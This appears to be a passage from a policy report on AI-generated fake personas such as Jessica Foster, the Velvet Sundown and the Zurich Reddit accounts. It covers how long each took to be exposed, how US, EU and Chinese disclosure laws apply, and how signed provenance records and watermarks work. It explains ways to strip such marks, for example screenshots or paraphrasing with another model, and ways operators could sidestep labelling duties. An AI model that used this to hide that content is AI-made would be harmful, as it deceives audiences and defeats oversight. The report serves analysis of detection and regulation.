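Sources give two start dates for Jessica Foster. Diaz wrote in Fast Company that the Instagram profile went live on 14 December 2025. The Washington Post's report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a first video on Thanksgiving, 27 November. The Daily Beast also puts the first post in November and quotes nearly the same caption as the Post. The AI Incident Database noted both dates and chose the earlier one, which has better support. Fast Company's report of 11 March 2026 came 104 days after the first video, or 87 days if Diaz's date is right.

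Fast Company was not first, however, because Diaz found Foster through Spanish coverage of fake pictures from a White House reception for Lionel Messi's team. The real visit was on 5 March, according to New Lines Magazine's *Despite the Trophies, Messi Will Never Mean What Maradona Does for Argentines*, so coverage of those pictures can't have begun before day 98. An earlier Spanish report on Foster could still shorten the time to exposure by a few days.

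For the Velvet Sundown, the date of the first Reddit accusation, 25 June, comes only from VIVE, a technology company's blog. It is probably right or nearly right, because Stereogum reproduces an X post from 26 June that already called the band "all AI". MusicRadar's *There's not a shred of evidence on the internet* probably appeared before Stereogum's article of 28 June, because it says the band had almost 350,000 listeners but no social media accounts, and an Instagram account in the band's name opened on 27 June. The evidence was therefore public within 23 days of the first album, and the band's admission followed on day 30.

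Sienna Rose is the least certain case. The BBC's count of uploads, reprinted by FBC News, starts on 28 September 2025. Several music publications concluded that the singer was probably AI on 14 January 2026, 108 days later. But The Star dated the debut to 2024, which would make the interval at least 379 days. Early releases showed a red-haired white woman. The Black soul singer who became popular came later, so that version went unexposed for less than 108 days.

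Blanchard's first articles appeared on unknown days in April 2025, between 113 and 142 days before Press Gazette's report.

### Three clocks

First doubt, published evidence and removal or labelling each need a separate clock. All three clocks in this table start at the first appearance.

| Persona or network | Days to first doubt | Days to published evidence | Days to first removal or label |
|---|---|---|---|
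| The Velvet Sundown | 20 | 20–23 | 15–23 |
| Sienna Rose | Unknown | 108 | Unknown |
| Jessica Foster | Unknown | 98–104 | 111–115 |
| Margaux Blanchard | 60 at most | 113–142 | 15–60 |
| Zurich accounts | No confirmed doubt | 147–176 | 14 at most, for 21 of 34 accounts |
| PRISONBREAK | Unknown | 273–303 | None reported |
| San Francisco Download | Unknown | 852 or more | Unknown |

Foster's is the only case in which the evidence clearly came before the removal. The account posted a new picture on Wednesday 18 March, while the Post was preparing its report, and La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026) described it as already removed on 22 March. Instagram therefore removed it 7 to 11 days after Fast Company's article.

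In Blanchard's case, the order was reversed. Wired withdrew its article in the second half of May, 82 to 98 days before Press Gazette exposed the byline. The first private doubt may have come even earlier. Tobitt reports that the editor who had received the doctored academic papers thought he might have been one of Blanchard's first targets.

Reddit also acted early when it hid 21 of the Zurich accounts, but users of the forum heard nothing for months.

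A label can have little effect even though it is public. Deezer (2025) introduced its AI labels on 20 June, the day the Velvet Sundown's second album came out, and Stereogum saw the band's label on 28 June. The label could have been up since 20 June, five days before the Reddit post. But Deezer (2026) flagged more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, or about 37,000 a day, and most of those labels never became news. The Velvet Sundown's label mattered because reporters who already doubted the band found and repeated it.

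Some newer penalties will be harder to date. Under rules it announced in August 2026, Instagram could stop recommending unlabelled AI profiles in Reels and Explore (Lacsina, 2026, *Instagram cracks down on AI influencers pretending to be real people*). These profiles stay online, so outsiders may not notice the penalty.

### Waiting and checking

These intervals make exposure look like slow work, but most of the time passed before anyone with a reason to check had looked. In five cases, an identifiable event started the investigation that led to published evidence:

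- **Sienna Rose:** Selena Gomez used a song on 12 January, and critical articles appeared 2 days later.
- **The Velvet Sundown:** the press followed the Reddit post within 3 days.
- **Jessica Foster:** Fast Company published 6 days after Messi's White House visit.
- **Margaux Blanchard:** Press Gazette published at most 20 days after Furedi received the pitch about Gravemont.
- **PRISONBREAK:** the Citizen Lab published 100 to 130 days after the prison video.

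For Sienna Rose, checking took about 2% of the 108 days. For Blanchard, it took less than a fifth of the interval, even if Furedi received the pitch on 1 August. A faster detector would hardly have shortened either delay, because most of the time passed before anyone questioned the personas.

The PRISONBREAK researchers spent over three months finding the other accounts, comparing their habits and considering who might be running them. This was a much larger job than showing that one singer had no past.

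### Signals and investigators

Each signal has only one or two cases, so ranking the signals by speed would mean very little. For example, Deezer's detector flagged both musical acts, but the published evidence came after at most 23 days for the Velvet Sundown and 108 for Sienna Rose. The second case probably took longer because fewer people had asked publicly about the singer until a celebrity used one of the songs, not because the software was slower.

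In June 2026, Deezer opened its detector to playlists from all the major streaming services, so a listener who suspects a band on Spotify can now check its music straight away. That could shorten the time between suspicion and evidence, but a listener still has to become suspicious first.

Private records quickly revealed problems to the people who held them. Wired's payment form exposed a problem within two weeks of publication, and Reddit's filters caught most of the Zurich accounts in about the same time. Anyone who knew how to read a web page's source could have seen the shared code behind the San Francisco Download, but it went unexamined for at least 852 days because hardly anyone had a reason to look.

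Ordinary users raised the earliest known doubts about the Velvet Sundown, Sienna Rose and Jessica Foster. Journalists then gathered and published most of the evidence, and they also exposed Blanchard and the San Francisco Download. PRISONBREAK was the only case in which academic researchers published first. Nobody outside the research team exposed the Zurich accounts.

Only one of the seven investigations led to a named operator, and it concerned the persona that had lasted longest. The reporters in that case asked who ran the site, which took them to Chapin. When a persona is exposed quickly, the investigation often ends before anyone asks that question.

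Journalists can also get a persona removed quickly by asking the right company about it, as Press Gazette did with Business Insider. Instagram removed 21 of 23 AI-made accounts that Indicator had found promoting the gambling site 1win. But Indicator's list covers only cases in which its reporting had an effect, so it can't show how often companies ignore such reports, as X seemed to do with the Citizen Lab's list.

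Removing an account doesn't always end the deception. After Foster's account disappeared, other accounts replaced it, using the same pictures, according to NDTV's *Blonde US Army soldier posed with Trump, Putin, Zelensky. She was AI*.

### Audience size

Sienna Rose, Jessica Foster and the Velvet Sundown all had hundreds of thousands of followers or listeners before the press covered them. This timing gives some support to the idea that a persona gets caught once enough people have seen it, since more viewers mean more chances that one of them can spot an error, such as the wrong text on an Army name tape. The San Francisco Download, which had very few readers, went the longest without being exposed.

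But size alone doesn't explain when the exposures happened. Foster's posts had received more than 100,000 comments by the time of the Post's report, and some commenters had called the account AI, but their suspicions stayed in the comments. The story spread widely when the Messi pictures reached Spanish sports journalists, who knew who had attended the reception and could publish in a newspaper. Similarly, Gomez's post put Sienna Rose in front of people who hadn't chosen the music. Spotify's recommendations had the same effect for the Velvet Sundown. GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) traces the band's songs to Discover Weekly feeds and to playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers.

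Blanchard's case doesn't fit the idea. Wired and Business Insider have large readerships, but the decisive doubts came from a payment form and from an editor who never published the article.

Exposure can also create an audience. Within days of the Reddit post, the Velvet Sundown had 474,341 monthly listeners, according to The Next Web's *A viral band on Spotify is probably AI* (2025). A week later, The Fader put the figure at a million. Press coverage probably doesn't explain all of this growth. Spotify counts everyone who has listened in the past 28 days, so a band that released its first music on 5 June would see its total rise until 3 July even if it attracted the same number of new listeners each day. Berklee reports a later rise to over 1.4 million, which is harder to explain this way. Curiosity about the scandal is a likely cause, though the third album may have helped.

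Journalists also prefer to write about large accounts, so the exposed personas would have large audiences even if audience size made no difference to who got caught. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to list personas without regard to whether they had been exposed, then compare how many large and small ones got caught each month.

### A median of seven

The median in the table is Blanchard's 113 to 142 days, or about four months, but one changed date or one added case can shift it. If Sienna Rose debuted in 2024, the median becomes the Zurich accounts' 147 to 176 days. Adding The Irish Times' invented columnist, whom the newspaper disowned after four days, lowers the original median to between 111 and 125 days.

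The median also covers only personas that somebody exposed. Even among personas that will eventually be exposed, the table over-represents short intervals, because most of its cases began recently. A persona launched on the same day as Jessica Foster had existed for just over a year by early December 2026. If exposing it takes two years, it can't appear in a table like this one until late November 2027.

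## What disclosure laws require, tested on the exposed cases

Of the laws that could now make an operator label an AI persona, only California's 2019 bot law was in force while the Velvet Sundown, Jessica Foster, Melanskia and the Zurich accounts went unlabelled. The cases can still show what each law would require of someone who launched a similar persona today.

| Law | In force from | Who must disclose | What triggers the duty |
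|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | 1 July 2019 | Anyone who uses a bot on people in California | Deceiving them to encourage a sale or influence a vote |
| New York's synthetic performer law | 9 June 2026 | A seller who creates an advertisement | Knowing that a computer-made performer appears in it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | The provider of an AI system | The system interacts directly with people |
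| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | The deployer of an AI system | Publishing a deep fake, or unreviewed AI text on a matter of public interest |
| California's customer service law (AB 1609) | 1 January 2027 | Businesses with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Using a service chatbot that people could take for a human |
| California's synthetic performer law (SB 1050) | 1 January 2027 | Whoever creates an advertisement and has it published | An AI-made performer appears prominently in it |

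### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are "not the result of a person". Running such an account is legal. An operator breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

1. The account is a bot.
2. It communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
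3. The operator intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. The operator's purpose is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
5. The operator does this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable. Platforms and web hosts have no duties under the law.

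The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Suppose Ruth Tolley, the imaginary ferry captain, is run entirely by software and tells Californians that her seaweed capsules cost $20 and contain kelp. If both statements are true, her followers are wrong about who is talking to them but arguably not about the content of the message. If she adds that the capsules cured her stiff knee, the content is false too, because she isn't a real person.

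### When a person posts by hand

Moore almost certainly didn't run a bot in this sense. The student in the TikTok videos was AI-made, but Moore prompted every video, so each post was the result of a person.

Accounts that mix human and automated work are harder to classify. Suppose Tolley's operator posts ten AI-made videos a week by hand while software writes and sends 90 replies in Tolley's name. Software carries out 90% of the account's actions, but the law doesn't give a percentage for "substantially all". In an early commentary for business trial lawyers, ABTL (2019) noted this gap and added that "the result of a person" is just as uncertain. It gave the example of a customer service account that might not be a bot because an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. Tolley's operator could exploit the same uncertainty by personally writing some of the replies.

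The law's definition of "person" adds to the confusion because it includes corporations. Under a literal reading, posts that a company's software produces are the result of a person, so nothing a company runs would count as a bot. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the law with so little effect.

In 2025 California legislators tried to widen the definition of a bot. The Assembly committee analysis of *AB 410* describes a version that replaced "person" with "human being" and added accounts whose posts are the result of generative AI. A bot would have had to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, and answer truthfully if anyone asked.

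That wording would have covered Moore's student, because AI made the videos. But it would also have covered a real baker who lets ChatGPT write all her posts about her own bread. She would have had to tell customers, falsely, that she was "a bot and not a human being". According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), a committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, and it went no further that year.

### The customer service law

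The chatbot disclosure law that California's governor signed on 28 September 2026 addresses a different problem, annoying customer service chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis of the bill that AI chatbots had become common "and everybody hates them". The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), forbids large businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to mistake the chatbot for a human, the business must clearly disclose that it isn't one. When a customer asks for a human, the business must also make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day.

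None of the exposed personas worked in customer service for a company of that size, so the law would not have covered them. But its test is much easier to apply than the one in the 2019 law. Prosecutors only have to show that the chatbot was likely to mislead a reasonable customer, not what the business intended or how much of the conversation was automated.

### AI-made performers in advertisements

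The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that creates an advertisement for its product or service to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer it knows is in the advertisement. This duty applies regardless of who or what posted the advertisement. The act defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation intended to look like a human performance by somebody who is not recognisable as a real performer.

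The definition covers performers made with "a software algorithm" as well as generative AI. It could therefore include Lil Miquela, whose creators used computer-generated imagery, if she appeared in an advertisement. The law has no exception for characters the audience already knows are virtual. It also doesn't define "performer", and Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) suggests that the word could include digital extras.

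The law exempts audio advertisements, AI that only translates a human performer, and advertisements for films, games and other expressive works if the advertisement uses the AI performer in the same way as the work does. It also exempts newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that only carry an advertisement.

California's version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), is narrower in some respects. It covers only performers made with generative AI, and only if they appear "prominently", for example by demonstrating the product or delivering the sales message. The advertisement must state, in roughly these words, that the performer is synthetic or that "no human performer is depicted". Unlike New York's law, California's covers audio, so a podcast advertisement for mattresses read by an invented voice would need a disclosure in California but not in New York.

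An earlier proposal, SB 1146, targeted the AI-made doctors who sell supplements. It would have required a disclaimer when a synthetic performer plays a licensed medical professional in an advertisement for a health product. LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026) records that a committee held the bill on 13 August 2026. SB 1050 should still cover many of these doctors, because they usually deliver the sales message themselves.

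### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must design their systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI, and must put machine-readable marks in the content the systems generate. Deployers must label deep fakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The label must be clear and must appear by the time someone first sees, hears or reads the content.

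The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But they are the most detailed account of how the article should apply, and several of their examples closely resemble the exposed cases.

The duty to tell people that they are talking to AI covers bots on social networks. According to the guidelines, AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. However, the duty to inform people falls on the provider, and an operator may relay the system's replies to the audience. When Tolley's operator pastes a chatbot's reply into Instagram, the provider has informed the operator, but nobody has to tell Tolley's followers that the reply came from AI. The Commission considers such a reply outside the rule if a person has properly reviewed it and sends it as the main correspondent. This exception does not cover an operator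 who is only able to step in while the software chats.

Someone who builds a fully automatic persona may become a provider under the Act. But the definition covers those who put a system into service "under their own name or trademark", and an undisclosed operator avoids using their own name. A court might accept the persona's name instead, but the guidelines don't address this.

The duty to label deep fakes fits personas better because it falls on the deployer. It doesn't cover purely personal, non-professional use of AI, even when the person posts the deep fakes on social media. The use becomes professional once the person regularly makes money from it. A hobbyist could therefore run an AI-made nurse's account with a million followers and not have to label it until it earned regular income.

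Operators outside the EU have the same duty if they can foresee that people in the EU will see the deep fake. The Commission treats posting it on the globally accessible internet as meeting that condition. Sam, the Indian student behind Emily Hart, would therefore need to label similar paid work today, even though he created her for Americans.

### Whether an invented person can be a deep fake

New York and California wrote their advertising laws specifically for performers who match no real person. Before SB 1050, California regulated AI images of real people but not of people who don't exist, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

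The AI Act has no separate category for invented people, and its definition of a deep fake requires a resemblance to something "existing." A defendant could argue that Melanskia falls outside the definition because she resembles no existing woman. The Commission reads "existing" more broadly because the rule is meant to prevent deception, and a believable invented person can deceive people as well as a copied celebrity can. That reading excludes plainly impossible things, such as dragons or elephants driving cars.

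This reading is sensible given the rule's purpose, but it stretches the wording. If legislators had wanted to cover any realistic person, they could have left out "existing". The Commission's best textual argument is that the definition also covers objects and events. An AI-made picture of a flood can resemble real floods without copying a particular one, so a picture of a woman might resemble existing people in the same general way.

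If the Court of Justice chose the narrower reading, the duty to disclose would be weakest for the most thoroughly invented personas. Jessica Foster's operator would still have to label many of the pictures, because they show real people: Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Lionel Messi. The Velvet Sundown's band photographs and Melanskia milking a cow would probably need no label unless they resembled a real person or place.

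### The laws applied to five cases

The table assumes that the operator acts after each law has taken effect and that the Commission's reading of "deep fake" is right.

| Persona | California's bot law | New York's advertising law | EU Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown | Probably not covered: "the result of a person" | Probably not covered: "expressive works" | Covered, with a lighter duty for the songs: "evidently artistic" |
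| Jessica Foster | Unclear: "the result of a person" | Unclear: "advertisement" | Covered: "resembles existing persons" |
| Melanskia | Probably not covered: "the result of a person" | Probably covered, but unclear who must disclose: "produces or creates" | Covered, but unclear who must disclose: "under their authority" |
| Synthetic news site | Usually not covered: "purchase or sale", "vote in an election" | Not covered: "advertisement" | Covered for public-interest text, unless there is "human review or editorial control" and someone takes responsibility |
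| Zurich accounts | Not covered: "purchase or sale", "vote in an election" | Not covered: "advertisement" | Probably not covered: "sole purpose of scientific research" |

California's bot law doesn't clearly cover any of them.

The Velvet Sundown, a band with four invented musicians, described itself as guided by human creative direction, so a person probably uploaded the albums and wrote or approved the posts. New York's law exempts audio advertisements and most advertising for expressive works, but a T-shirt advertisement featuring the four musicians might need a disclosure.

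Under Article 50, the songs would qualify for a lighter duty because the European Commission lists AI-generated music in the style of existing artists as an example of a creative deep fake. The operator would still have to disclose the AI, but could do it in a way that doesn't spoil the music. The guidelines don't say whether the band's Spotify biography would be enough. Someone who hears one song in a playlist may never see the biography, and the Commission rejects disclosures people can easily miss.

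The publicity photographs are less clearly art, since they were meant to persuade listeners that the musicians existed. They would more likely need an ordinary label. None of this applies to the albums from 2025, because deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026 don't need labels.

**Jessica Foster.** Nobody outside the operation knows whether the account was a bot, because a person or a program could have posted the pictures. The account fits the other conditions of the 2019 law fairly well, since it presented Foster as real and sent followers to a page where they could pay for pictures.

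New York's law doesn't define "advertisement," so a court would first have to decide whether a picture of Foster beside Messi is one when the link to the paid pictures is elsewhere on the profile. The operator might also claim the exception for expressive works, arguing that the pictures of Foster advertised more pictures of the same character. But the photographs Silverman found on OnlyFans seemed to show a real woman. If they did, the AI-made soldier in the advertising did not match the product.

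Most of these questions don't arise under Article 50. The pictures were realistic, people thought they were real, and the account sent followers to a paid page.

**Melanskia.** This persona is closest to what New York's legislators had in mind. Josemaria Silvestrini sold the drink mix, but independent creators made and posted the videos. New York's disclosure duty applies to someone who deals in a product and "produces or creates" the advertisement. Silvestrini was clearly a dealer, but he could argue that the creators produced the videos, and the creators could argue that they weren't dealers. A court may well treat videos that a seller orders as the seller's own.

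California's new law, by contrast, applies to whoever creates the advertisement and has it published. This fits the creators but might not include a seller who only paid them.

In the EU, who owes the label depends on who controls the use of AI. A company is a deployer if it hires freelancers to use AI on its behalf and under its control, but not if it only orders an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to an agency. Ambrosia and Humann are arguing over a similar issue in an American court, where they dispute how closely Ambrosia directed the creators who promoted Rosabella. Even when a label is plainly missing, who owed it could therefore depend on private messages and contracts.

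Somebody would almost certainly have to disclose the use of AI. The Commission gives the example of a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product, and considers it too commercial for the lighter disclosure duty that applies to art.

The bot law fits a synthetic news site poorly because a website isn't obviously an "account", and readers of a free site usually buy nothing from it. A pro-Russian site that imitates a local newspaper before an election would come closer to being covered if it were automated and its operators meant to change votes.

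The EU's text rule covers politics, health, consumer safety, the economy and other subjects of public debate. An AI-written article on how different diets affect a disease needs a label even on a lifestyle site, but an AI-written fantasy novel doesn't. The rule would clearly apply today to the network of about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, since the company is French and the sites covered the conflict between Congo and Rwanda.

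An operator can avoid the label by having a person review the text and by taking editorial responsibility. Under the European Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject and check the facts, not just the spelling, and the text needs a label again if AI substantially changes it afterwards. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. The administrators of the South Florida Standard, who answered emails without giving their names, would not have met the last condition.

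Properly reviewing articles would take a large network far more work than labeling them. An operator who publishes 6,000 articles a month and spends 20 minutes checking each one needs 2,000 hours of work a month, or about a dozen full-time employees. A smaller site could easily review its articles and would then not have to give them an AI label, even if it published them under invented names. A realistic AI-made photograph of an invented reporter would still need a label.

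The same rule gives an odd result for Margaux Blanchard. If the person behind the byline used AI, that person was the deployer. Wired published the article but did not control the use of AI, so it would have had no duty to label the article. A proper fact-check by Wired could have removed the need for a label, but it would also have revealed that the sources didn't exist.

**The Zurich accounts** were probably the most automated of the five, but they sold nothing, and nobody has reported that they tried to influence an election. In the EU, their replies might otherwise have triggered two duties, because AI systems were conversing with people and often giving opinions on public questions.

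The AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a spoken test of whether people can tell AI from humans, where disclosing the AI to participants would ruin the result. The exemption would probably also cover an experiment on persuasion, which is similar. Research ethics and data protection law still apply, which matters because the Zurich team's system guessed users' ethnicity and politics from their posts. A campaign that used the same software to win support for a policy would not be exempt.

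### China, the UK and companion chatbots

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to more parties. AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead the public, and users who post AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must check uploads and add a warning when they find signs of AI. Anyone who posted pictures of Foster on a Chinese platform would have to declare them, whether or not the account sold anything or ran automatically.

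The UK has no general duty to label AI-made content. British consumer law and advertising rules forbid misleading claims, so using an invented customer to praise a face cream could still break them. An invented soldier who only posts pictures would be much harder to challenge.

Several American states regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. The California law described in Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) requires operators to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable user would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. Operators must also have safeguards against content that encourages self-harm. Injured users can sue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes.

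Companion chatbot laws deal mainly with people who have chosen to use a chatbot and may become too attached to it. Foster's followers thought she was a real woman. If software had answered their private messages, such a law might have applied to the conversation, but it would not have required a label on the pictures that attracted them.

### The case for narrow laws

American legislators keep disclosure laws narrow partly because the First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. Advertising gets less protection than other speech. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a state can generally require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that reduces confusion or deception. This standard comes from a 1985 Supreme Court decision.

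A sentence disclosing a synthetic performer meets that standard well. The committee thought the state probably had a substantial interest in requiring it, because AI-made performers can look flawless in a way no real person could, and some buyers care whether a company hires human actors. A similar requirement for political arguments on Reddit would face a much harder test.

Anonymity is part of the reason. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature, ruling for a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A bot label doesn't have to reveal a name, so an Iranian dissident could use an AI-made face, label it and stay anonymous. But the EU also expects agents to disclose whom they act for, which could expose such a person.

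Enforcing a disclosure law threatens anonymity more than the label itself does. A person wrongly accused of running a bot can most easily disprove it by revealing who they are. False accusations would be common under a broad law, since even the practised members of r/RealOrAI mistook a third of real items for AI. Legislators can reduce the danger by making the accuser prove the case, but an anonymous writer may still find it safer to stop posting.

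Artists have a different complaint, because a label can ruin a work that depends on uncertainty. Lil Miquela attracted much of her early attention because people didn't know what she was. The EU lets artists choose a less intrusive form of disclosure, but a character that must be disclosed as artificial at first sight can't keep people guessing for two years. That restriction is fair when artists present an invented person as real to the general public, but it is harder to justify for a short film or a gallery piece whose audience expects a trick.

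Too many labels could also make people ignore them. Business groups that opposed SB 1050 argued that an early version would require disclosures even for incidental or obviously fictional characters. They wanted a label only where the performer would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered. Legislators partly accommodated them by limiting the law to generative AI and prominent performers. Reason Foundation approved of building on existing false advertising law instead of creating a separate system (*California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach*, 2026).

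### The case for broad laws

The argument for broader laws is that a fake persona deceives its audience whether a person or a program posts it. Foster's followers believed in a soldier who didn't exist, however her posts were published. If a law covers only automated accounts, operators can easily avoid it by posting manually, and investigators have to prove automation they can't see. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that sponsored SB 1050, said, "People deserve to know who is selling to them." The union also wants companies to hire its members, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

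Defenders of narrow laws can answer that audiences were misled about authors long before AI. Politicians used speechwriters, novelists used pen names, and copywriters invented satisfied customers. A rule that covers only AI would leave Joseph Wales free to invent an American identity as long as he wrote the articles himself.

But AI changes the scale. A copywriter can invent a few customers in an afternoon, while the Chinese agency interviewed by The New York Times made about 1,200 videos a day. Existing fraud laws usually require someone to investigate each false claim separately. Under a label requirement, a regulator can instead check whether a video was labeled, which is simpler, at least when there is good evidence that the person in it is AI-made.

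This argument gives much stronger support for laws that don't depend on automation than for laws that cover every kind of speech. Laws in New York and California already apply whether a person or software publishes the content, but only to advertising. The EU also covers unpaid posts from professional operators and unreviewed news text, so its rules would apply to Foster and the synthetic news sites.

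Accounts like the Zurich ones remain the hardest to regulate. Their invented life stories could mislead people about matters no less important than supplements, but an American law against them would restrict political and personal argument, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Limiting the disclosure duty to software that converses without human review would exempt the baker and the pseudonymous novelist. But it would again require proof that an account was automated, and an operator could avoid the duty by reading and approving each reply before it was posted.

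## Labels, hidden marks and enforcement

An operator who is supposed to label a persona can leave the label off. A regulator then has to notice the persona, show that AI made the content and identify someone to fine. The operator won't help, so the evidence has to come from the file, the platform or the company whose AI system made the content.

Suppose a realistic picture on Instagram shows Ruth Tolley, the imaginary ferry captain, with a jar of her seaweed capsules. The image generator may have attached a signed record to the file and hidden a watermark in the pixels. Either could show a regulator that the picture came from an AI system, if it is still there and the regulator can read it.

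### Signed records

Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. The main standard, called Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. It works roughly as follows:

1. The generator finishes a picture and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture.
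2. It writes a record containing the hash, the name of the tool and a statement that AI made the picture.
3. The company signs the record with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the company.
4. If someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds another signed record and keeps the old one.
5. Anyone with a checking program can verify the signature and compute the hash again. If the picture has changed without a new record, the hashes won't match.

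For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with OpenAI's video generator Sora and examined the clip's metadata, which mentioned Sora and contained the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

Such data is tamperproof, as the Post calls it, only in the sense that OpenAI's signature is very hard to forge. The whole record is easy to delete. A screenshot of Tolley's picture, for example, is a new file with no record, and it looks like an ordinary photograph that never had one. The standard therefore helps honest publishers prove where a picture came from much more than it helps investigators catch someone who is hiding its origin.

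### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when the signed record is gone. With Google's SynthID, one neural network makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, and another learns to recognise them even after cropping or compression. Heavy editing or redrawing the picture with a different AI model can still destroy the pattern.

| | Signed record | Watermark |
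|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Company, tool, time and later edits | Often only that a particular company's system made the content |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Usually still detectable |
| After uploading | Lost if the platform strips it | Usually still detectable |
| Who can read it | Anyone with a checking program | Whoever has access to the company's detector |

The Post reported that in October 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google let the public use its watermark detector. Google added a check for its own images to the Gemini app the following month. Open access also lets an operator keep editing a picture until the detector no longer recognises it.

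Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to influence the choice of words. In a simplified version of SynthID's method, a secret key and the preceding words give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The language model proposes two words, and the program keeps one that scores 1 if it can. Both words score 0 only a quarter of the time, so the expected share of words scoring 1 is

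**1 − (1/2)² = 75%, compared with 50% in text written without the key.**

A 400-word article would have about 300 such words instead of 200. Chance would rarely move the count by more than 20 or 30, so the watermark is easy to detect. Even if an editor's changes reset the scores of half the words, the article would still have about 250. A 40-word Instagram caption would have about 30 instead of 20, and about 25 after the same editing, which could easily happen by chance.

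Real watermarks are weaker than this example because a model often generates the same candidate word twice, especially in factual writing. Translating the text or having an unmarked model rewrite it resets every score. A synthetic news site that writes with one model and paraphrases with another could therefore remove the watermark without anyone reading the articles.

Companies have nevertheless started to mark text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's output, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

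### California's AI Transparency Act

California's act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026. It originally covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). On 30 September 2026, an amendment called SB 1000 removed that threshold and changed several duties, with immediate effect.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains what the act now requires of any company whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California. The company must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system creates or alters, as far as this is technically feasible. The disclosure has to contain:

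- the company's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The last item helps prevent false accusations. A real ferry captain who used AI to brighten the sky behind her would have a different disclosure from an invented captain. The act also exempts minor modifications, such as cropping and colour changes.

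The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The company must also provide a free tool that lets people check whether its system made or altered a file. Before SB 1000, companies also had to offer users a visible label, but using it was optional, and someone running an undisclosed persona was unlikely to use it.

An investigator looking at a synthetic news site in California might find a mark in a reporter's AI-made portrait. The articles may have none, because the act doesn't cover text.

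It also has limited reach over modified models. If a company knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But the company doesn't have to monitor its licensees, and someone who anonymously downloads a model and deletes the watermarking code is unlikely to be identifiable.

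### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act is broader because it covers text as well as images, audio and video. Companies must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, with methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible.

The rule applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave companies until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. The delay covered only the companies' marking duty, so an operator who published a deep fake in September still had to label it, even if it was made with an older system. The grace period had ended by 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) confirmed that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so it is far too early to judge the rule by its results.

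The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies can comply. DLA Piper (2026) explains that, under the code, no single technique can meet all four requirements for content that may spread online, and most content should have at least two layers of marking. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the two layers are signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC thinks only C2PA currently fits the code's description of the metadata.

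Companies can also keep a registry of fingerprints or logs of what their systems produced. If an operator has stripped a picture's metadata, an investigator could still compare the picture with the registry. However, the code makes this layer optional.

There is no agreement yet on how robust a mark must be. Tech Policy Press's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that companies will at first rely on their own tests, so regulators may struggle to show that a fragile watermark breaks the rule.

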